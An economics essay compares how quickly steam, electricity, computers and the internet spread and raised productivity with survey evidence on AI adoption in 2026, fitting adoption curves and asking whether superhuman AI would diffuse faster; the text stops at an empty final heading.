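Earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to reach most of the economy. Steam supplied as much of Britain's power as water did about 60 years after James Watt's patent, and electricity ran half of American factory machinery nearly 40 years after the first power stations opened. But both technologies were still poor or expensive at the start of those periods. The delays are much shorter if counted from the first version that most customers had good reason to buy.

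### Light bulbs, dynamos and microscopes

Economists call steam, electricity and computing general-purpose technologies. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) give three criteria in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*: people adopt the technology widely, it leads to many further inventions and new ways of organising work, and it keeps improving. Their example is the dynamo, which turns motion into electric current. The light bulb doesn't qualify. It raised productivity by helping people see their work better and have fewer accidents, but it added nothing more to growth once every workplace had bulbs.

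A third kind of invention, such as the microscope, makes research more efficient. Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI has the characteristics of both the dynamo and the microscope.

The dynamo's benefits were bound to arrive more slowly than the light bulb's. A workshop got the full benefit of a bulb as soon as it was installed, but much of the dynamo's benefit came from factories and machines that nobody had yet designed when the first power stations opened.

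### Steam

Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, measures steam's spread from 1769, when Watt patented his improved engine. An earlier start would also be defensible, because Britain already had about 5,000 horsepower of steam power in 1760. It came from older engines such as Newcomen's, which burned more than twice as much coal as Watt's for the same power.

| Year | Steam horsepower in Britain | Water horsepower | Steam's share of all power | Yearly cost of one steam horsepower |
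|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | 6% | £33.50 |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | 21% | £20.40 |
| 1830 | 160,000 | 160,000 | just under half | £20.40 |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | 90% | £8.00 |
| 1907 | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | 98% | £4.00 (in 1910) |

The costs are for a textile mill in a district with cheap coal, except the first, which is for an engine at a mine.

The last column gives the reason for most of the delay. Steam power cost as much in 1830 as it had in 1800, and for many purposes a waterwheel was still good value. Watt's engines worked at low pressure. High-pressure engines burned far less coal but needed stronger boilers, and they became economical in textile mills only after the invention of the Lancashire boiler in the early 1840s. Even in 1870, mining and cotton accounted for almost half of all steam power, and farms hardly used it.

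The effect on the economy came late too. Crafts estimates that steam, including railways, added 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of British labour productivity (output per worker) between 1800 and 1830, 0.20 points from 1830 to 1850, and a peak of 0.38 points from 1850 to 1870. He puts the delay at about 80 years. The published version, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts 2004), puts the peak about a hundred years after Watt's invention. The two figures correspond to the start and end of the 1850 to 1870 period. Counting from the Lancashire boiler instead, that period began within about ten years.

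American manufacturers also adopted steam power fairly quickly once it became cheaper than water power, which in most places happened only in the 1850s. By the 1860s, steam supplied more horsepower than water.

### From one large motor to a motor on every machine

Factories changed little inside when they switched from water to steam power, according to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983). A single wheel or engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling. Leather belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were working, and one breakdown could stop the whole factory.

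The first electric factories, from about 1883, kept this arrangement but replaced the steam engine with a motor. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms. The owners could use cheap water power from a dam upriver, but the work on the factory floor did not change.

In the 1890s, some manufacturers began to divide their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a shorter shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning 5,260 feet of shafting, or about 120 feet per motor. A department could shut down when it had no work, or stay open late without running the rest of the plant.

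This typically cut coal use by 20–25%. But fuel usually made up only 0.5–3% of the cost of a product, so the saving was less than 1% of total costs, too little to persuade most owners to rebuild a working factory.

The larger gains came from unit drive, in which every machine has its own motor. With no shafts overhead, managers could arrange the machines in the order the work passed through them. Cranes could carry heavy pieces through space that belts had filled, and workers had better light and cleaner air. In 1901, the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised manufacturers' reports that output had often risen by 20–30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers.

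Unit drive also made it practical to build single-storey plants with the machines in a line, so that materials moved steadily from one end to the other (David and Wright, 1999, *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*). The walls didn't have to support heavy shafting, so builders could make them lighter.

### Why the productivity gains came in the 1920s

By 1904, most observers expected unit drive, in which each machine has its own electric motor, to take over for nearly all large tools. Yet electric drive of all kinds made up less than 5% of American factories' capacity for driving machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929. A logistic curve through the 1899 and 1929 figures, with a ceiling of 100%, takes about 31 years to go from 10% to 90%. The same calculation for steam's share of British power, using figures for 1800 and 1870, gives nearly 90 years.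 American homes electrified at a similar pace to factories. David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, reports that about 3% of homes had electricity in 1899 and that it took roughly two more decades to reach half.

The factory figures include motors that merely turned the old shafts. Nobody collected comprehensive data on unit drive, but Devine concludes that it became the main form of electric drive only after the First World War. The evidence is technical debates, textbooks and the design of machine tools. In 1926, a General Electric engineer still recommended group drive for many purposes.

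Several obstacles had slowed unit drive:

- Toolmakers had built their machines to run from belts and pulleys. In 1904, several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30% of their products for unit drive.
- Unit drive often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to cope with its own machine's heaviest load.
- Few factories could buy cheap electricity. In 1909, factories generated the power for 64% of their motor capacity themselves. Ten years later, utilities supplied 57%, after their prices had fallen substantially in real terms.
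- Older plants still worked. One shoe factory in Maine ran its line shafts with an electric motor until 1962.

Waiting to rebuild factories can cause a long delay even if everybody agrees that the new system is better. Suppose factories last 40 years and their owners change the layout only when rebuilding. If the factories' ages are evenly spread, 2.5% of them change each year, and half still have the old layout after 20 years.

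In the 1920s, American manufacturers had cheap power, suitable machines and a favourable climate for investing in new plants, and their productivity grew much faster than before. For about three decades, manufacturing output had grown less than 1% a year faster than the labour and capital that went into it. David and Wright estimate that this difference rose above 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

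Unit drive was probably only part of that cause. Total factor productivity, meaning output relative to labour and capital together, rose by 76% in manufacturing over the decade. If every factory had switched to unit drive in those ten years and gained 30%, this would explain less than half of the rise. Early adopters' reports may understate the gains that better machines and new buildings later made possible, but assembly lines were also spreading. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and real industrial wages rose to 50–70% above their level a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about hiring, and workers stayed longer.

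The delay of some forty years between the first power stations and the productivity surge was therefore partly due to events that had little to do with electricity. Britain's experience supports this, since it electrified its factories faster than the United States had but got less out of it. It built most of its national grid only between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s its factories had about as much electric drive as American ones. But total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by only 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937, up from 0.6% before the First World War. David and Wright suggest that differences in schooling and management account for some of the gap with the United States.

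### Computers and the Solow paradox

In 1987, the economist Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics" (Kishtainy, 2025, *A New Industrial Revolution?*). His observation became known as the Solow paradox.

David replied by comparing the computer with the dynamo. He counted from around 1970, when Intel produced its memory chip and microprocessor. By that count, 1990 was about as long after those inventions as 1900 was after Edison's lamp and the first power stations, and electricity had barely entered factories by 1900. The argument depends on that start date. Electronic computers had existed since the 1940s, so someone who counted from then would have had more reason to be disappointed by 1987.

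David was right that computers were still early in their spread. He estimated that only about 10% of firms used computers at all in 1990, according to *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online summary of his article. As a measure of intensity, David and Wright cite computers' share of all the services American businesses got from their equipment. That share was at most 1.5% in 1979, 4.9% in 1985, 13.8% in 1990 and 18.4% in 1992.

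Productivity growth rose a few years later. The table uses growth accounts that Crafts adapted from the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel. Information technology here means computers, software and telecommunications equipment. Its contribution includes the equipment that businesses used and the rising efficiency of the industry that made it.

| Period | Growth of US labour productivity, per year | Contribution of information technology |
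|---|---|---|
| 1974–90 | 1.36% | 0.68 points |
| 1991–95 | 1.54% | 0.87 points |
| 1996–2001 | 2.43% | 1.79 points |

Growth sped up by 0.89 percentage points after 1995, while information technology's contribution to growth rose by 0.92 points, so information technology accounts for the whole acceleration. The acceleration began about 26 years after the microprocessor.

Crafts was more struck by the first row. When Solow made his remark, information technology already accounted for half of American productivity growth. It was adding 0.68 percentage points a year, more than steam ever had. American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, which raises computers' measured contribution relative to steam's. But Crafts estimates this effect at a little under 0.2 points, and subtracting it still leaves computers above steam's peak of 0.38. He suggests that the real paradox may be how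 much people expected of computers. He had already reached much the same view in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (2001), by comparing steam, electricity and computing.

This kind of accounting shows that a technology can make a large contribution to growth even when overall growth is disappointing because the rest of the economy is improving slowly. It doesn't show how fast productivity would have grown without computers, since firms would have spent some of the money on other equipment.

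### The productivity J-curve

Official statistics may also misstate how much a new technology raises productivity. A firm that buys computers has to work out new processes, retrain its staff and sometimes change what it sells. National accounts measure this investment poorly, even when it is worth a lot to the firm. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) models how this makes measured productivity growth too low while firms are reorganising and too high when the benefits arrive. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, like the letter J.

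Suppose a firm has 100 workers, each of whom makes one unit of goods a year. For two years, ten of them redesign the production process instead of making goods. Their work is worth as much as the goods they would have made.

| Year | Goods produced | Value of the redesign work | Measured output per worker | Actual output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
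| 3 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 115 | 0 | 1.15 | 1.15 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% in the second year and rises by 28% in the fourth, while actual productivity is level for three years and then rises by 15%. Some of that 15% is a return on the 20 units' worth of work that went into the redesign. A statistician who missed that investment would treat all of it as a gain in efficiency.

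Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied their model to American data on research, software and computer hardware. They estimated that total factor productivity was 11.3% above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017, so official growth was too low by about 0.3 percentage points a year between those dates. Software had the larger effect. The gap closes in the example, but it did not close in the data because firms kept investing in software.

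The J-curve is hard to test while it is happening. If the redesign in the example had been a waste of time, the firm's measured productivity in the second and third years would have been the same. A dip can therefore occur whether or not the technology will eventually pay off, and an enthusiast can explain away almost any bad figure by pointing to unmeasured investment.

Low adoption can sometimes explain a slow start in productivity growth without any hidden investment. If a technology makes its users 30% more productive but only 5% of the economy uses it, total productivity rises by 1.5%. This is essentially Crafts's explanation for steam, and it also explains much of electricity's early history.

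### The internet and the shrinking lag between countries

How quickly the internet spread depends on the start date. About half of American adults were online by 2000. That was 31 years after the internet's forerunner, the ARPANET, connected its first computers in 1969, but nine years after the World Wide Web, the version that ordinary people wanted, opened to the public in 1991.

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. The 2008 draft put the average at 47 years, with a standard deviation of 39 years. With that much variation, the average is a poor forecast for any particular technology. Differences between technologies explained 54% of the variation, while differences between countries explained only 18%.

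The 45 years are the time between a technology's invention anywhere in the world and its arrival in a given country, not the time it takes to spread through an economy. Many of the countries are far from the inventor and much poorer. A country could adopt a technology the year after its invention and still take 30 years to get it into most of its factories.

Comin and Hobijn found that newer technologies arrived sooner than older ones throughout the two centuries they studied, so the trend began long before digital technology. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, extended the work to 31 technologies, including recent digital ones, in 139 countries. It estimates that the adoption lag averaged 50 years in the period before 1950 and fell to 15 years in the period after 2000.

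Some of that fall may arise because newer technologies have had less time to spread. A technology invented in 2005 can't yet have a lag of 40 years, since the countries that will adopt it in 2045 are not yet in the data. But other evidence supports a real acceleration. Comin and colleagues found that differences between countries in the use of a technology have shrunk three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. Even so, according to Fink and colleagues, developing economies still use the technologies they have adopted only about half as intensively as advanced economies do.

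### Technologies that spread quickly

Hybrid maize, which Griliches studied, went from 10% to 90% of Iowa's maize land in about four years. Fink and colleagues point out that hybrid seed required no new equipment, unlike most of the industrial innovations in a similar classic study. A farmer could also try it on one field first and see the result at harvest. Hybrid maize was more like the light bulb than the dynamo, because farmers could benefit from it without redesigning their farms.

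Railways were much bigger and still spread fast. Britain's first major line, between Liverpool and Manchester, opened in 1830. By the early 1850s the country had about 7,000 miles of track, including the main trunk routes, and by 1855 the railways' capital was worth 30% of a year's national output. Crafts estimates that between 1830 and 1850 railways added 0.16 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while stationary steam engines added only 0.04, although Watt had patented his design six decades earlier.

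Railway customers had to change little. A mill owner could send cloth by train without moving a loom. The railway companies did the difficult and expensive work themselves, and investors gave them the money to do it quickly.

Countries that adopt a technology later can also adopt it quickly, because they can learn from the pioneer's mistakes. Britain and Japan both electrified their factories quickly this way, and Japan's factories had a much shorter age of steam beforehand.

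### What the record can support

The best evidence comes from very few cases. Baily and colleagues list 16 general-purpose technologies, beginning with the domestication of plants, but economists have detailed growth accounts for only a handful of them. David and Wright doubt that history has been long enough for as many separate revolutions as such lists contain. Some entries overlap, as steam engines and railways do. The lists are also biased towards technologies that succeeded, since nobody calls a technology general-purpose if few people ended up using it.

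The start date can change the answer by decades, even for a single technology.

| Technology and measure | Start of the clock | Level reached | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, share of British power | Watt's patent, 1769 | just under half, 1830 | 61 |
| Electric drive in US factories | first power stations, 1881 | 53%, 1919 | 38 |
| Electric drive in US factories | first reliable motors above one horsepower, 1885 | 53%, 1919 | 34 |
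| Electric drive in US factories | alternating-current motors on sale, 1892 | 53%, 1919 | 27 |
| Computers, share of services from US business equipment | microprocessor, about 1970 | 18%, 1992 | 22 |
| Internet, share of US adults | ARPANET, 1969 | about half, 2000 | 31 |
| Internet, share of US adults | public World Wide Web, 1991 | about half, 2000 | 9 |

A forecast of how fast customers will adopt a superhuman system starts at general release, so it should be compared with the later start dates for earlier technologies. Watt's patent is more like an early research result than a finished product. But a system that was very expensive at launch would resemble the steam engine of 1800, which was available to buy but which most people had no reason to buy.

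David and Wright themselves warned against using the dynamo to predict the computer's future. In 1999 they thought it fair to say that it was too early to be disappointed, but not that productivity had to surge or that computers would spread along the same curve. Both depended on private decisions and public policies that had not yet been made.

Reorganisation does not explain every delay. Kishtainy says that each technology required it, with steam bringing workers into factories, electricity changing production lines and computing changing offices. Yet a mill with a waterwheel could switch to steam without much rearrangement, and the price of steam power held it back. Reorganisation was a much larger obstacle for electricity than for steam. A better or cheaper product shortens delays caused by price but may do little about those caused by reorganisation.

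People had to do the work in both cases. Engineers spent decades on boilers, and toolmakers redesigned their lathes. Utilities also had to teach their customers. In 1905, Detroit Edison offered to lend manufacturers motors and to do the engineering and installation for free, because buying a motor didn't automatically make a factory more productive. Overcoming Bias' *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow* infers from this history that AI will also need decades to have a big economic impact, but none of the earlier technologies could do any of the reorganising itself.

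## How quickly is today's AI spreading, and how deeply is it used?

By autumn 2026, three in five working-age Americans used generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code), and a quarter of American businesses used AI of some kind. But workers used it for only about one working hour in twenty.

Most of these figures come from three surveys. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* reports the results of a quarterly survey of adults aged 18 to 64 about generative AI. The polling company Gallup asks employees about AI in general and publishes a regularly updated summary, *Artificial Intelligence*. The Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have recently used AI, and Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reprints the results.

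| What the survey measures in the United States | Latest figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Adults aged 18–64 who use generative AI for any purpose | 60.8% | August 2026 |
| Employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% | August 2026 |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | 40.5% | August 2026 |
| Employees who use AI at work a few times a week or more | 32% | August 2026 |
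| Businesses that used AI in the last two weeks | 25.0% | 1 November 2026 |
| Employees who use AI at work every day | 16% | August 2026 |
| Share of all work hours spent using generative AI | 5.3% | August 2026 |
| Share of all work hours saved by generative AI | 2.1% | August 2026 |

When Gallup first measured AI use at work, in spring 2023, 21% of employees used it, according to TechDefused's *Half of American workers now use AI on the job*. Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* reports that by spring 2025, 40% used AI and 8% used it daily. Since then, the number of daily users has doubled, while the total number of users has grown by only a third. About 30% of users now use AI daily, up from 20%.

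In May 2026, 45.2% of workers used generative AI for their job and it took up 6.3% of work hours, according to *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI at work* (Nordqvist, 2026). Both figures were lower in the tracker's latest reading, in August. Holidays might explain a summer dip, so August 2025 is a fairer comparison. In that month, 37.4% of workers used generative AI, according to SmartBrief's *AI's productivity is finally hitting the real economy*, and it took up 5.7% of work hours, according to The National. A year later, more workers used it, but it took up a slightly smaller share of work hours. This may be sampling noise, since Gallup found use still rising in August 2026.

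Revenue differs from a count of users, because one heavy user can pay as much as hundreds of light ones. OpenAI was already taking in about $20 billion a year at the end of 2025. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, points out that a few areas such as software engineering might buy enough AI to justify the industry's investment. AI companies' sales could therefore grow very fast while most firms hardly use their products.

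### Why surveys of firms give anything from 25% to 88%

Surveys of firms disagree much more than surveys of workers do. The Census Bureau's 25% is the lowest of the recent figures:

- Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* uses spending records and finds that 46.6% of businesses pay for AI.
- Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and 69% of their firms used AI.
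- Allen cites a survey of American executives from November 2025 which implies that 78% of the labour force works at a firm that uses AI.
- Goldman Sachs found 86% among former participants in its training programme for small businesses, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026).
- The consultancy McKinsey found that 88% of organisations use AI in at least one function, as cited in Gordon (2026), in *The paradox at the core of the AI revolution*.

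Estimates of AI use differ partly because some surveys count firms and others count workers. About 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees, while firms with at least 250 make up 0.9% of the total but employ 56% of the workforce. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) puts average AI use over six surveys to early October at 40.7% for these large firms and 23.3% for firms with one to four employees. Weighting each size group by its share of employment raises the national figure for those surveys from 23% to about 34%.

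Allen thinks differences in sampling and in what each survey counts are probably the main reason for the disagreement. Weighting by employment can explain only part of it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32% when weighted by employment. The executive survey's figure from almost the same time, also weighted by employment, is 78%, so weighting accounts for only 14 points of the 60-point gap.

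The wording of the question also affects the measured adoption rate. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", and the last readings were around 10%. It then asked about "any of its business functions", and the figure rose to 17%. Ramp had complained that the old question was hard for a software company to answer and left out finance, sales and customer service. Allen suggests that firms that have answered the survey before may still think the question means substantial use. But executives may feel some pressure to say their company uses AI.

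The highest figures come from the least representative samples. Someone who has taken a Goldman Sachs business course is probably more ambitious than the average small-business owner. A company with 50,000 employees can truthfully tell McKinsey that it uses AI in at least one function even if only one department has a chatbot.

The Census series is the best guide to how many firms use AI, because it represents businesses of every size and repeats the same question often. Since 19 October 2026, following an executive order, the survey has asked whether a business uses "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The new name seems to have made little difference, as the readings before and after the change were 24.6%, 24.2% and 25.0%. But journalists could now report that a quarter of American businesses use Super Intelligence, although these businesses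 are using ordinary chatbots and forecasting software.

### How much of the work AI does

We can estimate how much a typical user relies on AI by dividing the tracker's share of work hours spent with generative AI by its share of workers who use it. If users work average hours, they spend about 13% of them with AI, or roughly five hours of a 40-hour week. They save about two hours a week, or about 24 minutes for each hour of use. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives average only 1.5 hours of use a week.

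Most firms that have adopted AI use it in only a few parts of the business. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that 57% of adopters use it in three or fewer business functions. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 86% of respondents had adopted AI, but only 18% of those adopters, or 15% of all respondents, had fully integrated it into their core operations. The gap between adoption and deep use is even wider in McKinsey's figures. According to Gordon, 21% of adopters have redesigned their workflows end to end. Only 6% of organisations report that AI has had an effect of more than 5% on operating profit, the same share as in 2025.

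*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that this is because the models can't yet do most of people's work. The study surveyed workers about which tasks they use generative AI for, then compared people who do very similar work. According to the St. Louis Fed's summary of the results, also titled *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), at least a fifth of the workers in more than 80% of occupations use AI. The share reaches half in only 40% of occupations, and on fewer than 3% of job tasks.

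In most occupations, some people already use AI while most of their colleagues don't. If one accountant finds a model useful and another has never opened it, adoption could rise even without a better model. Some non-users may have tried AI and found too many mistakes, and they might change their minds about a superhuman system. Others may lack permission or training, or may not be interested. In Gallup's August poll, only 26% of employees said their organisation had communicated a clear plan for using AI.

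The share of work hours also counts only the time that people spend with AI, so it misses AI that runs unattended in a company's software. If a firm replaced ten employees' chatbot sessions with an automatic system, the survey would show less use of AI even though AI was doing more of the work. This omission matters little while such systems are rare. The National cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which found that the use of agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) was still in single digits in almost every business function in 2025. The omission would matter a great deal for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which could do whole jobs unattended.

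### Differences between countries and kinds of business use

In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) measured who uses Claude and what for. They divided each country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population, so a score of 1 means average use per working-age person.

| Country | Claude use relative to population |
|---|---|
| Israel | 7 |
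| Singapore | 4.6 |
| South Korea | 3.7 |
| Canada | 2.9 |
| Indonesia | 0.36 |
| India | 0.27 |
| Nigeria | 0.2 |

By this measure, the average working-age person in Singapore used Claude about 23 times as much as the average Nigerian. People in richer countries generally used it more, and for more kinds of work, whereas over half of all use in India was for coding. The data are from August 2025 and cover only one company's app, so they would understate AI use in a country where people prefer ChatGPT. Still, a 23-fold gap is too large to be explained entirely by which chatbot people prefer, and it fits the historical pattern in which poor countries get a technology fairly soon but use much less of it.

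Businesses that connect Claude to their own software through the programming interface handed it a task to complete in 77% of uses, compared with about half of conversations in the app. The share of app conversations in which users delegated a complete task with little back-and-forth also rose, from 27% to 39% in eight months.

The tasks that business customers used Claude for most tended to cost more than the rarer ones, so price seemed to matter little to these customers. This suggests that a superhuman system would find buyers even if it were expensive, at least among the early adopters in this sample. But Appel and colleagues found that complex tasks depend on giving the model the right background information. Even with a superhuman model, a firm whose records are scattered across old databases and employees' memories would have to collect them first.

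### Investment, jobs and productivity

AI has so far had a large effect on investment in the American economy and a small effect almost everywhere else, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). The evidence in this Federal Reserve staff paper is mostly from before July. Spending on data centres has climbed sharply, pushing up the prices of memory chips and other components. Together with higher software prices, these increases were enough to raise overall inflation. The companies that make AI models now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. Adoption is growing fast, but most firms still use AI lightly or not at all.

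Carollo and colleagues found that AI has had small and mixed effects on jobs, with some evidence of harm to workers early in their careers. Productivity growth has risen in recent years, but they think most of the rise began before generative AI could have caused it. They expect large and lasting productivity effects later.

As a rough check, if workers turned every saved hour into extra output, the tracker's saving of 2.1% of work hours, built up over the 3.7 years since ChatGPT's launch, would have added almost 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth. That would exceed steam's contribution at its peak. But workers may spend some of the saved time on other things, and people are poor judges of how long a task would have taken without AI. Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported no effect on productivity or employment over three years. *AI, Productivity,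 and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found American executives more positive, although measured gains were smaller than the gains they perceived.

Payroll figures can't show how fast AI is changing work either. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) models a 50% improvement in AI's efficiency. If every firm benefited at once, paid working hours would drop by 4.6%, which would be obvious in the data. If the same improvement spread over seven years, the largest drop would be 0.23%, too small to notice. American payrolls through early 2026 show no sudden drop, which is equally consistent with slow diffusion and with no effect at all.

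On 16 November 2026 the Fed's chairman, Kevin Warsh, met economists, investors and company heads at a conference in San Francisco to discuss how AI might affect the economy. They considered outcomes ranging from widely shared growth to higher unemployment, according to CNA's *Fed's Warsh says emerging technologies to have 'significant impact'*. Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026) reports that the economists told Warsh that firms, not the technology, set the pace of adoption, and that the use of AI is "wide but shallow". The surveys support the claim that use is wide but shallow well. It is harder to establish that firms set the pace, but the large differences in AI use between people in the same occupation are some evidence for it.

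The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who co-leads the Fed's task force on AI, made a related argument at the conference. According to Cato Institute's *Marc Andreessen’s Comments Make the Case for a Rules-Based Fed*, he divides the economy into fast sectors, such as media and consumer electronics, and slow ones, such as health care, education and housing, where regulation holds back new technology. But in Census figures for early October, 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses used AI, compared with 24.6% of all businesses. Andreessen could reply that the survey counts both writing up notes and treating patients as adoption, and that a clinic can use AI for notes long before it is allowed to use it for treatment.

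### AI, computers and the internet at the same age

Bick, Blandin and Deming's tracker compares generative AI with earlier technologies at the same age. Its main result is that generative AI took a third as long as personal computers to be used by about 44% of workers.

How the spread of generative AI compares with that of computers depends on the starting date chosen for each. Esposito and Zhang distinguish three possible starting points: the scientific breakthrough, the first usable product, and the version that became a mass standard. For computers, these are the microprocessor in 1971, the first mass-market machines in 1977 and the IBM PC in 1981. For generative AI, they choose AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, then GPT-2 in 2019 and ChatGPT in 2022. In 1993, 46% of American workers used a computer at work, and generative AI reached a similar share, 45%, in the spring of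 2026.

| Start of the clock | Years for computers to reach 46% of workers | Years for generative AI to reach 45% | AI's speed relative to computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | 22 | 13.5 | 1.6 times |
| First usable product | 16 | 7.2 | 2.2 times |
| Mass standard | 12 | 3.5 | 3.4 times |

The tracker's "third of the time" matches the last row. With the August figure of 40.5%, AI would be only about 2.6 times as fast as computers, which reached that level around 1991 if their use grew steadily between surveys.

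Whether AI has spread faster at work than the internet did can depend on the start date chosen. About 42% of American workers used the internet at work in 2001, six years after it opened to commerce. Generative AI took slightly longer than that to reach a similar level if counted from GPT-2, but a little over half as long if counted from ChatGPT. Esposito and Zhang start from GPT-2 and conclude that AI's spread at work has been fast but has a precedent.

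ChatGPT's release is a better starting point than GPT-2's for judging how customers respond to a generally available product, since hardly anyone had a use for GPT-2 at work. By the same logic, adoption of the computer should be measured from 1977 at the earliest, and probably from 1981. On that basis, AI has spread about two and a half to three and a half times as fast as the computer, and faster than the internet by a smaller margin.

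AI has this lead partly because an office in 2022 could use ChatGPT on the computers and internet connections it already had, whereas an office in 1981 had to buy the computer. All these comparisons also count anyone who uses the technology at all, so a worker who asks a chatbot one question a month counts the same as someone who spent all day at a word processor in 1984. AI's lead may therefore be smaller when measured by work done.

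### Fitting the adoption curve

The Census series is regular enough to fit the logistic curve introduced earlier. The Bureau asked the same question 24 times between November 2025 and early October 2026, and the share answering yes rose from 17.3% to 24.6%.

The data can't determine the ceiling, so we have to assume one. If 60% of businesses will eventually use AI, the first reading is 29% of the ceiling and the last is 41%. Let p be this fraction. Then ln(p / (1 − p)) rises from −0.90 to −0.36. On a logistic curve, it rises in a straight line with slope k. The best-fitting line through all 24 readings has a slope of 0.60 a year. On that line, adoption reaches half of the ceiling, or 30% of businesses, in June 2027, and 90% of the ceiling in early 2031.

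Repeating the calculation with other ceilings gives quite different dates. Here saturation means 90% of the ceiling.

| Assumed ceiling | k | Halfway to the ceiling | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of businesses | 0.81 | April 2026 | end of 2028 |
| 60% | 0.60 | June 2027 | early 2031 |
| 80% | 0.53 | May 2028 | mid-2032 |
| 100% | 0.50 | early 2029 | mid-2033 |

Changing the assumed ceiling therefore moves the saturation date by four and a half years. Recent data barely help us choose between the curves. For 1 November 2026, the curve with a 40% ceiling predicts 24.3% and the one with a 100% ceiling predicts 24.6%, while the actual reading was 25.0%. A year later the predictions would be 31% and 35%, a large enough gap for the survey to distinguish between them.

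The share of firms using today's AI products seems unlikely to reach 100%, since most firms are tiny and some of them do almost no paperwork. A ceiling of 40% seems low, because the share among the largest firms is already higher. These are only guesses, and a small firm that has no use for a chatbot now may find a use for a later product.

The curve also fits rather poorly. All four versions are too low at both the start and the end of the series, because growth sped up during the year. With a ceiling of 100%, fitting only the first 12 surveys gives a k of 0.39 and saturation in mid-2035, while fitting only the last 12 gives a k of 0.65 and saturation in late 2031. Better models went on sale during those months and may have attracted more firms, but advertising or the example of competitors may have done so too, and the series is too short to separate these causes.

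Businesses' plans have been a better guide to adoption over short periods. Around the end of 2025, businesses expected adoption to reach 22% within six months, according to the Census Bureau's working paper, and in July 2026 it was just under that. Allen notes that the previous year's expectations were also about right. But few businesses could say how they would use a system that nobody has built.

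### Why the curve says little about superhuman AI

The Census series would not show existing AI users switching to a superhuman system. Such a system would probably raise the ceiling on adoption. For example, a four-person plumbing firm may have no use for a chatbot but still want a system that answers the phone, orders parts and does the accounts. The ceiling could be lower than today's if the developer restricted the system to vetted customers. Nobody can predict either effect from the 2026 data.

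The fitted k may be misleading too. It describes how fast firms start using a tool that an employee can try in an afternoon. Handing whole jobs to a TED-AI would be a larger change, and business software that requires large changes has spread slowly. Gordon's example is enterprise resource planning systems, which run a company's accounts, stock and orders from one place. They took 33 years to reach 57% of American firms, while smartphones reached 80% of Americans in seven. A superhuman system might spread more like the smartphone if it could set itself up, but today's chatbots provide almost no evidence about that.

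A forecast of how much work superhuman AI will do should start from the share of work that AI does now. The closest available measure is the share of work hours spent using AI, and it can't support a forecast. It fell from 5.7% in August 2025 to 5.3% in August 2026, so a logistic curve through those two points would have a negative growth rate and never reach saturation. If we replace the August 2026 figure with May's 6.3% and assume a ceiling of 50% of work hours, the growth rate is about 0.15 per year and AI use reaches 90% of that ceiling in the mid-2050s.

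## Would superhuman AI spread faster than earlier technologies?

Superhuman AI would probably spread faster than electricity or the computer did, because customers could use it on equipment they already own and it could do some of the work of fitting itself into their businesses. How much faster depends on why AI does so little of the economy's work today. If the reason is that models still can't do most jobs, a better model could change that quickly. But if customers are slow to reorganise, that would delay the use of a better model too.

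### The internet, ordinary language and falling prices

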